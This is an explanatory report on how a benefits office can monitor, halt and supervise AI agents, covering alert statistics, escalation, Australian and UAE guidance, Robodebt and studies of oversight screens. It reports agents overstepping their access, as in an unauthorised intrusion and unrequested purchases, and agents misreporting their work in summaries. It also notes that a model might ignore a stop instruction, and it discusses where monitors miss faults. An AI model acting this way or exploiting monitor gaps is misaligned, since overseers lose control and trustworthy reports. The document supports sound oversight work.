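NIST's control AU-6, as given in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, requires an organisation to review its audit records for inappropriate or unusual activity and its possible impact, report the findings to named people or roles, and adjust the level of review when credible information shows that the risk has changed. None of these duties requires the recipients to act on the findings. The organisation decides how often to review, what counts as unusual and who receives the findings, so it could comply by looking for failed logins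 once a month. The benefits office could instead have software check every record on arrival, have monitors review the results daily, and double its random sample for two weeks whenever the supplier changes the model. An office that cannot do the review itself can authorise another organisation to do it, according to the guidance reprinted by Open Security Architecture.

### The monitor's working day

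Suppose the unit has two monitors on duty, each with six productive hours a day. Every day they rework 20 random cases from the original evidence, at ten minutes each, and eight of the previous day's 40 approved reductions, at 12 minutes each. This takes about five hours. The remaining seven hours are enough for about 80 alerts, at five minutes each, and the evening comparison of approvals with payment changes. Once a week they also review the appeals and complaints.

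| Method | A fault it finds | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | In one run, the agent asks three times for other people's files | The agent takes the wrong wage from the right file |
| Comparison with a baseline | 60 proposed reductions by eleven o'clock instead of about 15 | Two wrong reductions a day ever since the agent started |
| Random sampling | The agent overlooks rent increases and proposes no change | A fault in one case in 5,000 |
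| Appeals, complaints and other outcomes | An employer reported the wrong wage, and every system repeats it | Harm to people who never complain |
| Review of approvals | An officer approved a cut that the payslip does not support | Anything that never reached an officer |

Fixed rules are cheap and easy to explain, but they catch only the faults that somebody has anticipated. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written "behavioral envelope" that sets out everything an agent-native application may do. A layer between the agents and their tools enforces these limits and produces audit events, much as the benefits office's gateway does. Rules about single actions can still miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. Deloitte's *AI observability and monitoring* makes a similar point about access controls, which restrict entry to a system but cannot detect what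 the agent is trying to do.

Monitors can use a baseline without such foresight, but it only reveals large changes. If reductions arrived independently and averaged 40 a day, most days would have between 27 and 53, so two extra wrong ones would not stand out. Real claims also bunch on Mondays and in September, so the monitors should compare each day with the same weekday in the same season. The comparison will not reveal a fault that was there from the start, because the baseline already includes it.

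If the monitors review 20 random cases a day, a fault that affects one case in 100 has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample on any one day and a 63% chance over a five-day week. The monitors should draw the sample from all 1,000 cases, including those in which the agent proposed no change. Sampling also gives the office its only estimate of how much the other methods miss.

Outcomes can reveal errors that internal records don't, but they come late and in small numbers. If an approver lets 100 wrong reductions through in a year and one claimant in 20 appeals, the office will get five appeals, some months after the reduction. The monitors should group successful appeals by the reason they succeeded, and treat two with the same reason as a possible pattern.

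### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an office's AI agents take 20,000 actions in a day, and 20 of them are improper. A monitoring tool catches 90% of improper actions and wrongly flags 2% of proper ones. It raises 18 correct alerts and about 400 false ones (2% of 19,980), so only about 4% of its alerts are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are improper, *s* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the share of proper actions that it wrongly flags, then:

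Share of alerts that are real = *ps* / ( *ps* + (1 − *p*) *f* )

Because *p* is only 0.001 here, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. A perfect catch rate would add only two real alerts a day. For half the alerts to be real, the tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of proper actions. The share of alerts that are real also falls as the agent improves. With two improper actions a day instead of 20, the same tool would raise about 402 alerts, of which two would be real.

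Reviewing 418 alerts at five minutes each would take about 35 hours, but the two monitors have time for only about 80 alerts. The table compares three ways to reduce their workload, using invented but plausible rates.

| Arrangement | Alerts read | Real ones among them | Improper actions missed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 418 | 18 (4%) | 2 | 35 |
| Rank the alerts and read the top 80 | 80 | 14 (18%) | 6 | 6.7 |
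| Run a second check on every alert | 56 | 16 (29%) | 4 | 4.7 |
| Apply the tool only to the 200 payment changes | 13 | 9 (69%) | 11 | 1.1 |

The ranking places alerts higher when they have more evidence behind them or more harm at stake. The table assumes that the first 80 alerts in this ranking include 14 of the 18 real ones, compared with three or four in a random order. Monitors should still open a few alerts from the bottom of the list each day, or they will never find out if the ranking is poor.

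The second check, perhaps a program that recalculates the award from the payslip, confirms 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. It needs to use different evidence than the first tool does. If both relied on the agent's summary and the second check confirmed half of the false alerts, the monitors would be left with about 216 alerts.

Limiting the tool to payment changes gives the highest share of correct alerts because improper actions are more common there. The calculation assumes that ten of the 200 payment changes are improper. But the narrower tool would miss the ten improper lookups and letters, one of which might have disclosed a claimant's address to a violent former partner. The office could keep the narrow version for payments and write a few strict rules for disclosures.

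Grouping alerts also saves time. When the earnings register listed some wages twice, that one fault led to dozens of wrong proposals, and opening them one by one would have taken a monitor hours. Software can group alerts that share a data source or a version of the agent's instructions, so that the monitor can investigate them as one incident.

### Who hears about a fault, and how soon

A monitor who has confirmed a fault should already know whom to call. Tarleton State University's *AU-6*, its version of the control, directs the staff who review logs to report incidents to the owner of the information resource "and/or" the chief information security officer. The "or" means a finding could go only to the owner. In the benefits office, the owner is the head of benefits, whose targets depend on the agent, so the office sends serious findings to at least two people with different interests.

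| Level | Example | Who must know, and when | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A slip that harmed nobody, such as a duplicate lookup | Benefits team, in a weekly list | Records it |
| 2 | One claimant has the wrong award | Approvers' manager, the same day | Checks for similar cases |
| 3 | A pattern that affects several claimants | Head of benefits and risk director, within 30 minutes | Suspends the affected permission first, then calls |
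| 4 | The agent has acted outside its authority, disclosed data or left gaps in the records | Chief executive, security lead and data protection officer as well, within 15 minutes | Halts the whole agent first, then calls |

At levels 3 and 4 the monitor acts before she calls anyone, because at 100 cases an hour the agent could handle another 50 while she waited half an hour for a reply. If the head of benefits does not answer, the monitor calls the deputy and keeps the halt in place. A monitor who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one, and nobody should penalise her for a false alarm.

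The gateway has to enforce the halt, because the model might not follow an instruction to stop. The office should rehearse the halt on a test copy every few months and check what happens to actions already on their way to the payment system.

### Half-finished cases

A halt catches cases at different stages, and each stage needs its own treatment:

- The agent has only read files and calculated. An officer starts again from the claimant's message, because the text that the agent had built up may contain the faulty wage.
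- A proposal is waiting for approval. The gateway withdraws it, and an officer decides the case afresh.
- An officer has approved a change, but the gateway has not made it. The gateway suspends the approval until the officer has checked whether it relied on the faulty source.
- The payment has changed, but no letter has gone out. An officer restores the old amount or sends the letter herself the same day, since the claimant cannot appeal against a cut she does not know about.
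- The gateway sent a request and received no confirmation. Someone looks in the payment system before anyone tries again, or a one-off payment could go out twice.

The office should use the links between records to find and undo only the changes that relied on the faulty data. Undoing everything the agent has done since nine o'clock would be quicker, but it would also cancel correct increases, and it could not recall a letter that had already been sent.

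### Who may restart the agent

After a level 3 halt the head of benefits decides in writing whether the agent may restart, and the monitoring unit may object. After a level 4 halt the chief executive decides, because the head of benefits authorised the settings that may have failed. Before either of them signs:

1. Engineers have identified the cause and fixed it, or removed the permission it affected.
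2. The repaired agent has given the right answers on a set of old cases with known results, including those that went wrong.
3. Someone has listed every claimant the fault may have affected, and an officer is responsible for each case.

The Australian addendum recommends several methods for evaluating agents, including testing them against sets of this kind, which it calls ground truth evaluation. It also recommends that agencies keep approved, numbered versions of prompts. Agencies can then return to an earlier version if a new instruction caused the fault.

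On its first day back, the agent might take a quarter of the cases, with officers approving every payment change. They would have 50 changes to approve. The ten reductions would take 12 minutes each and the other 40 changes six minutes each, which adds up to six hours' work for one officer.

### Australia's agentic AI addendum

The most detailed government text on monitoring agents is an addition to the Australian government's AI technical standard. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addition on 4 June and expects it to let authorised staff monitor agents in real time, intervene, and pause or stop them.

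The legal force of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is not entirely clear. The addendum calls itself "best practice guidance" that agencies are expected to apply together with the main standard, yet it divides its criteria into things agencies "must" do and things they "should" do. According to *The Australian Government's AI technical standard*, a summary of the main standard by the IT supplier Interactive, agencies have to meet the required criteria to satisfy a statement in the standard, while the recommended ones are good practice. On that reading, an agency that skips a "must" fails to meet the standard but has not necessarily broken a law.

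Criterion AGT.8.1 is a "must". Agencies have to test and monitor each agent continuously, as well as the whole system of agents and its interaction with its environment. Digital Transformation Agency lists 13 things this may include, which cover:

- Each agent's conduct: drift away from its goals, breaches of its rules or permissions, unexpected patterns, and the sequence of its actions. One example is an agent that may not delete emails, audit logs or datasets.
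- Several agents together: whether their goals stay aligned, and how the system resolves conflicts.
- Tools and memory: failed calls, misuse, injected instructions, and stored information that is stale, duplicated, leaked or corrupted.
- The environment and the running of the system: changes in constraints and authorisations, and alerts for high computing load, delays or heavy use of tokens, the units of text that suppliers charge for.
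- The division of monitoring work, so that duties do not overlap.

This list omits appeals, complaints and whether people's payments are correct. The design criteria require ways to gather user feedback, but an agency could follow every monitoring example and still not notice that its agent is applying the law wrongly.

The addendum also does not require the monitor to be independent of the approver anywhere in its statements on governance, design, data, models, evaluation, monitoring and decommissioning. One official could therefore be the human accountable for the agents' decisions, oversee the agents and handle escalations. The advice to prevent overlapping duties might even discourage a second review of the same case, although it is probably meant to prevent wasted effort. Agencies must also plan for kill switches, but neither the design criteria nor the decommissioning criteria specify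 who may restart an agent.

### Control towers

Criterion AGT.8.2 recommends but does not require a control tower, a central layer where business teams, system owners and governance teams can see which agents are running and what risks and costs they create. A tower may show live dashboards, trace errors, keep audit trails and recommend or automate the response to an incident. It may also check that each agent uses the best model for its price. Putting all this in one place saves money, but the office should be careful about who runs it, because a team that both chooses cheaper models and sets the alerts has a reason not to look for the errors those models make.

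The UAE says it has a control tower for its whole federal government. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai on 14 October 2026, AI minister Omar Al Olama said that "every agent that is deployed needs to be plugged into" it and that both agents and humans carry out audits, according to the state news agency WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). In a longer quotation in Gulf News, he adds that the tower logs every action and "specific thought" of each agent. The thoughts are presumably the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the action. Emarat Al Youm's *عمر العلماء* (2026) also describes continuous audit by AI systems and employees.

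These are a minister's spoken remarks, and none of the three accounts includes the employees' names, the number of records they read or details of who can halt an agent. AI auditors that ran on the same model as the agents would be a weak check. Aben Pagar, a consultant quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, says that governance frameworks in the Gulf are generally clear as strategy but still maturing in daily operation.

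A tower also shows only the agents connected to it. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen recounts that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, the country's benefits agency. The agency found out in September, when OpenAI told it. McMullen, who runs a company that sells controls for agents, concludes that governments need their own records. Here, those records would have been the portal's security logs, since no government had connected the intruding agent to a tower.

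### Central or departmental monitoring

A central unit can find faults that no single department would notice. If ten departments use the same model and it misreads one payslip layout, each might see two odd cases a month, while the central unit would see 20. CSC-ESA's *AU-6(4): Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting* describes an addition to NIST's review control that applies the same idea within one system by combining records from several components for analysis. A central unit can also afford specialists, and it does not answer to a minister whose own agents it may have to stop.

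The main argument against leaving all monitoring to the centre is the volume of alerts. Fifty offices using the benefits office's monitoring tool would send the centre 20,900 alerts a day, enough work for 290 monitoring staff. A central store with records of every agent in government would also be an attractive target for attackers, and if it failed, all the departments would lose their monitoring at once.

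Departmental monitors know the work better. Dubai's finance department, an emirate body rather than a federal one, runs a group of agents that check other public bodies against financial legislation. According to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي تطبّق أول نظام امتثال مالي عالمي مدعوم بـ «الذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيلي»* (2026), the system logs the agents' steps, prompts, outputs, time and cost, and each human review. Finance officials are well placed to spot a misread regulation in such a log. But the department also promotes the system for producing reports in under a minute, and a monitor inside the department may hesitate to say that those reports are wrong.

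It is probably better for departments to read the alerts first, and for both departments and the centre to have the authority to stop an agent. The centre would receive every level 3 and 4 incident, a daily count of the rest, and its own copy of the records, which it could sample without asking. A department could then not keep a serious finding to itself, and the centre would have few enough cases to read them properly.

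### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear public example of a benefits system that continued despite repeated warnings, although it involved no AI agents. The Department of Human Services averaged annual tax data to calculate what people on benefits had earned each fortnight, and software then issued debt notices automatically. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average income over the year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

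Most of the monitor's daily methods would have missed this fault, which was that the rule itself was unlawful. The software followed the rule, the baseline contained the fault from the first day, and a reviewer who recalculated a debt under the same rule would have got the same answer. The people who could see that the rule was unlawful were lawyers and tribunal members.

Public servants warned the government about robodebt. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in 2014 a departmental official had reservations about the proposal because nobody had tested it with policy, legal or outside experts, and that a director shared these reservations but felt pressed for time. In the same year, internal lawyers also doubted that income averaging was lawful, but decision makers ignored their advice, according to *If legal advice isn't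 what the government wants to hear* (InDaily Queensland, 2022).

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, then began to reject the method. A minister quoted in Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* cites the inquiry's count of 424 cases. The tribunal could correct individual debts but could not end the scheme. The department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", in the words of the inquiry's report, and never appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against the scheme, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only five in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts. An office monitoring the scheme could have found the problem by reading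 the reasons for the first few decisions, but the number of appeals was too small to reveal it.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that her 400 staff could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 each, though they had other work. But it would have been enough for one lawyer to read the decisions the department lost and pass on those that questioned the method.

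Outside bodies did not stop the robodebt scheme either. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017, but his report did not address whether it was legal. The inquiry, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, said this gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". The government had already abolished the Administrative Review Council, which Crikey argues could have raised the alarm. Officials with the power to stop the scheme had received warnings but continued it until it was abandoned in 2020.

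The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations counts 18 that concern bodies such as the tribunal and the Ombudsman. One of these is to set up a system that identifies tribunal cases raising significant legal or policy issues and brings them to departments' attention. This would help when nobody has read the decision, but not when a department has read it and prefers to continue as before.

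The benefits office can make it harder for itself to keep using a reading of a rule that a tribunal has rejected. If a tribunal rejects the office's reading twice, the monitoring unit treats it as a level 3 incident and informs the chief lawyer and the board as well as the head of benefits. Within ten working days, the head of benefits must change the rule, appeal, or explain in writing to the board why the office will keep using it. Otherwise, the gateway stops accepting reductions under that rule. The government could still order the office to restore the rule, so the board should have the right to publish the tribunal's decisions and the board's own objection.

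## Showing agent behaviour to supervisors

An officer can refuse a wrong benefit cut only if she notices that it is wrong, and a single case produces at least 13 event records for her to look through. The monitors have more than 20,000 records a day. Both need software that presents the records in a form people can understand, but every such presentation omits some information.

### Six displays of the same records

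Take case 4471, in which the agent proposed cutting a claimant's award from £120 to £95 a week. The office could display it in any of these ways:

| Display | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | In what order did things happen, and how long did each take? | Which facts the decision relied on |
| Tree of nested actions | Which step started which? | Links between branches, and anything in a folded branch |
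| Graph of agents and data flows | Where did each piece of data come from, and where did it go? | The order of events, and flows that nobody recorded |
| Comparison of the proposed and current record | What will change? | The reason, and anything that should have changed but didn't |
| Map of many cases | Which cases resemble each other? | Details of each case, and rare faults |
| Summary written by a model | What happened, in a few sentences? | The steps it omits, and its own mistakes |

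A timeline of case 4471 would clearly show that the proposal waited 77 minutes for an officer. A tree helps more when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent's wage lookup appears under the step that requested it. Readers can collapse branches to fit a long run on one screen, but they won't notice a mistake in a collapsed branch.

Graphs work well for showing faults in shared data, such as the duplicated wages in the earnings register. In a routine case, a graph needs many boxes and arrows just to show that the wage came from a payslip.

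For approvals, the before-and-after comparison is the most useful display because it shows an action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. An officer who sees only a tool's name and a claim number has the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends one before-and-after comparison for a whole batch of related actions. In case 4471, that would put the payment change and the letter about it on the same page.

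A map shows each case as a dot and places similar cases close together, so somebody has to choose what counts as similar. If the software compares the wording of claimants' messages, the cases of two people harmed by the same misreading of a rule may appear far apart because one person wrote three pages and the other a single line.

### Why a summary must link to the records

Busy officers will probably prefer the summary, which is also the least reliable of the six. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing summaries with logs of their actions, using 5,851 sessions by real developers. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, the summary referred to about one action in eleven.

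When an agent had departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the actions it had taken. This is a bigger problem than omissions, which are expected in a short summary. Some summaries also made unsupported claims, such as one stating that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. Summaries were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete summary is a weak sign of trouble. These were all coding sessions, 83% of them with one product, and the measure of resemblance is coarse when a summary makes only four claims.

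Asking a second model to check the summary may not help much. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported each of 99 claims, it accepted 66, while people who checked the same claims by hand accepted 36.

The benefits office should therefore link each sentence of a summary to the event record behind it. Selecting "The payslip shows £150" would open the payslip. Selecting "We have told the claimant" would open the mail system's record that it accepted letter L-560, because the agent's request to send the letter would show only that it had tried. The screen should mark any sentence without a record as unsupported. Links can't reveal what the summary leaves out, so the screen should also list any document that the agent opened but did not mention.

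### The approver's screen

The approver of case 4471 is deciding whether to reduce one person's weekly award from £120 to £95. The top line of her screen shows this exact action and the resulting loss of £25 a week, or £1,300 a year. Three panels appear below it.

- Evidence: the claimant's full message, the payslip and the entry in the earnings register. The message gives her pay as £130 and the other two give £150. The screen highlights the disagreement.
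- Rule: version 9 of the earnings rule in plain words, with the calculation behind the £25 cut.
- Consequence: the date of the first lower payment, any other deductions from the award, and the letter that the claimant will receive.

The officer can approve, refuse, or put the case on hold while she asks the claimant a question, and the screen preselects none of these. A link opens the full log, which keeps the approval request short, as Singapore advises. The screen has to show the exact amount and date. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one call.

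The agent's summary is at the bottom and stays closed until the officer types in the weekly pay shown on the payslip. If her figure differs from the agent's, the screen shows both. At 30 seconds per case, this adds 20 minutes to the day's 40 reviews. Shi and DiFranzo, drawing on earlier experiments, warn that an interruption helps only if it makes people engage with the case instead of clicking once more. Copying a figure is hard to do without looking at the payslip, unlike ticking a box that says "I have read the payslip".

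The screen should leave out the queue length and the share of the agent's past proposals that officers approved. These figures encourage the officer to approve the proposal but are not evidence about this claimant.

### The monitor's screen

The next morning, case 4471 is one of the 40 reductions on the monitor's screen. She doesn't have to decide what this claimant should receive, so her screen starts with patterns:

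- The number of proposed reductions each hour, compared with the same weekday in earlier weeks.
- A map of the week's cases, grouped by the rule applied and by any disagreement between sources.
- A row for each approver, under a pseudonym, with the number of decisions, the typical time, the share refused and how often the approver opened the payslip.
- The state of the records, including the last heartbeat and any missing sequence numbers.

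Case 4471 is in a group of nine where the claimant reported less pay than the payslip shows. In all nine, the difference is about the amount that would be deducted in tax. The agent has handled these cases properly, but the office's form evidently doesn't tell people to report their pay before tax. An approver who saw four or five of the nine over a week could easily have blamed careless claimants.

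The rows for the approvers also show that one contacted the claimant in all five of her cases, while the other approved all four of his without contacting the claimant. Nine cases are too few to judge either approver, but the difference is a good reason to read the cases and ask whether the two understand the rule in the same way.

When the monitor opens case 4471, she sees the same evidence the approver saw. The software hides the approver's reasons until the monitor has recorded her own view. She has a button to suspend reductions but none to approve them.

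### Views for other readers

Developers, auditors and claimants need different information again. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for five kinds of reader, all connected to the same action identifier and the same source record. In the benefits office, the views might contain the following:

| Reader | What the view is for | Its content in case 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding a technical fault | Each call with its input, output and errors, with personal data masked |
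| Operator, here the monitor | Noticing current risks | Open alerts, and who is dealing with them |
| User, here the benefits officer | Knowing what the agent changed and what she can still reverse | The new award of £95, and the deadline for restoring £120 before the next payment |
| Auditor | Testing the authority and the controls | The rule version, the agent's permissions that day and the approver's delegation |
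| Affected person, here the claimant | Understanding and challenging the decision | The cut, its legal basis, the responsible office and the route of appeal |

When the claimant calls, she can quote the shared identifier on her letter, and everyone who deals with her complaint can open the record of the same action. Public documents rarely describe anything like this. Of the 63 sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only one clearly showed how a person could contest what an agent had done, and only two clearly showed how to recover from it.

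For public bodies in particular, Schmitz and colleagues make three recommendations about oversight tools:

1. Design the tools so that either an external technical team or subject experts can use them. Current products often combine both kinds of work in one interface, although public bodies tend to keep them in separate units.
2. Where officials without technical training supervise an agent as it works, design the interface with them and in their language. A benefits officer can act on "the payslip covers three months" but hardly on a chart of the model's error scores.
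3. Expect old systems and partly manual work. The tools should not assume that every step is visible, and they need a way to pass a case to a person when automated oversight falls short.

If a clerk in the benefits office checks a paper document by hand, for example, the timeline should show a gap labelled with the clerk's name. Otherwise the monitor may mistake two days without activity for a fault. The recommendations come from the literature and the six interviews with German officials. Schmitz and colleagues did not test an interface built on them.

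### What the user studies measured

Much of the early work was for people who build agents. In *AgentLens*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turned the events in a multi-agent system into a layered timeline so that users could trace the causes of an agent's behaviour. They reported that a user study supported its effectiveness and usability. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) introduced AGDebugger, which lets a developer edit a message between agents and rerun the task from that point. In the first part of its study, six people (four graduate students and two research scientists) used the tool to summarise the errors in two failed runs. In the second part, developers had 30 minutes to debug one failing run, and then rated the tool's usability and features. The participants already knew that something had gone wrong, but an approver must first find out whether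 there is a problem.

Docent, a tool released by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in 2025, gives monitors an overview of large numbers of agent runs by using language models to summarise, search and group them. Transluce presented it with examples of faults in benchmark runs. These show that the tool can reveal problems, but not how many its users would miss.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for agents that browse the web. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Twelve people with some knowledge of agents ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only 42% said they would like to use it often.

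*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a first study that probably draws on the same sessions, since it has the same three tasks and several identical remarks by participants. Of 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 gave a wrong result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, so people can evidently like a display and still miss half the mistakes. None of the three who noticed found the right answer.

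The same team then tried three ways of summarising an agent's finished work, again with twelve employees of a large technology company. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
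|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Each display was tested with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference between displays. The results still suggest that the approver's screen should show the evidence and requirements first and make the agent's process less prominent.

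In a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's actions and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, not a meaningful difference. They seemed to find errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the sample was too small to be sure. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect the row of green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. An approval screen with a green tick beside "payslip checked" could have the same effect.

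In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, they planted a defect in the agent's code. The automatic checks did not detect it, and the instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), while experience with agents made no measurable difference. An office should therefore probably choose approvers for their knowledge of benefits law rather than their familiarity with AI.

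Displays can also reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 participants. Problematic actions were less common when supervision centred on a plan, but participants' ability to correct those that still occurred did not improve to the same extent.

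None of these studies reports testing public officials. Results from technology workers checking a ticket price may not apply to benefits officers, who know their rules better but may have 40 cases to get through. The studies also used different measures. *Magentic-UI* and the AGDebugger study relied largely on ratings and observation, while the three studies from 2026 measured how well people found or corrected errors.

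### Automation bias among officials

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green critiqued 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before adopting a system.

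In three experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants in the Netherlands the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The studies had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, who were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second study, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whichever source it came from. The third study, with civil servants, did not repeat this result, perhaps because it took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The experiments are good evidence that people in that setting don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts. They don't show that officials check advice well, since people may defer to both equally. Participants also had to make the decision themselves, while an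 approver only has to click to accept a finished action.

People may come to rely more on AI tools as they use them. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors, but he gives no figures.

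The largest figures come from programmers who use coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company blamed approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many requests. The 97% figure alone does not prove this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe commands.

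In a more informative test, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937, according to the website Hyrax. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify giving its customers fewer prompts, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

People can also be fairly suspicious of an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions, such as by adding $12 travel insurance to an order. Those who had to decide on every action refused 142 of 238 excessive actions, or 60%. Another group first wrote rules for which types of action to allow, block or ask about. It received about 11 prompts per person instead of 18,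 but let through 148 of 245 excessive actions, or 60%. Participants approved 133 of those 148 when prompted. Reducing the number of requests therefore doesn't guarantee more careful answers. However, 18 decisions may be too few for fatigue to set in, and a shopper may decide that the insurance is worth having.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and attributes this to developers reading plans carefully but clicking through individual prompts. Developers may also reject sound plans because they have changed their minds.

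Interviews suggest that developers do some of their checking before an agent starts a task. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) anticipated failures and configured their agents to avoid them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said that they skipped the reasoning an agent displayed because it took too long to read or contained too much information. Approving without reading may therefore be a deliberate choice about where to put effort. That choice is defensible for a programmer who can undo a change, but not for an officer whose approval is the claimant's main protection.

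An officer's working conditions matter as much as her attention. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to name four requirements for oversight: enough knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it and timely intervention. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer may formally satisfy a policy while lacking the information, expertise or time to challenge the system. A better screen lets an officer observe the system's actions and gives her some knowledge of it, but it can't give her more than 90 seconds per case or protect her from a manager who dislikes refusals.

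### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that officers refuse or change. It is easy to count, so managers tend to like it. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that an officer stops, and *f* the share of sound proposals that she stops by mistake. Then:

Override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The office can count only the result, and many combinations of the three numbers produce the same result. Suppose two officers each review 400 proposed reductions, 20 of which are wrong.

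| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sound proposals stopped | 4 of 380 | 19 of 380 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Two officers can each override the agent in one case out of twenty, yet one protects most of the claimants who need it while the other does no better than choosing cases arbitrarily. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading the cases.

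The time an officer spends on each decision is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed it. A very quick approval is a warning sign, but a slow one proves less because the officer may have been doing something else. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code after finding the defect. An officer's confidence is not a reliable sign of careful review either, as most of the people who missed a defect in that study felt sure of their work.

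### Testing officers with planted errors

To learn how many errors officers catch, the office has to know where some of the errors are. It can plant them:

1. The monitoring unit copies a closed case, changes the personal details and adds a fault that the agent has made before, such as treating a quarterly wage as a monthly one.
2. The gateway puts the test case in an officer's queue. It keeps a sealed note that this is a test, so that whatever the officer decides, no payment changes and no letter goes out.
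3. Later that day, the software tells the officer about the test and shows her the fault.
4. The gateway labels the event records as a test, which keeps them out of the evening reconciliation and the statistics on real cases.

Officers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. Some test cases should contain no error, so the office can also measure how often officers refuse sound proposals. The office should use the results to improve training and screens.

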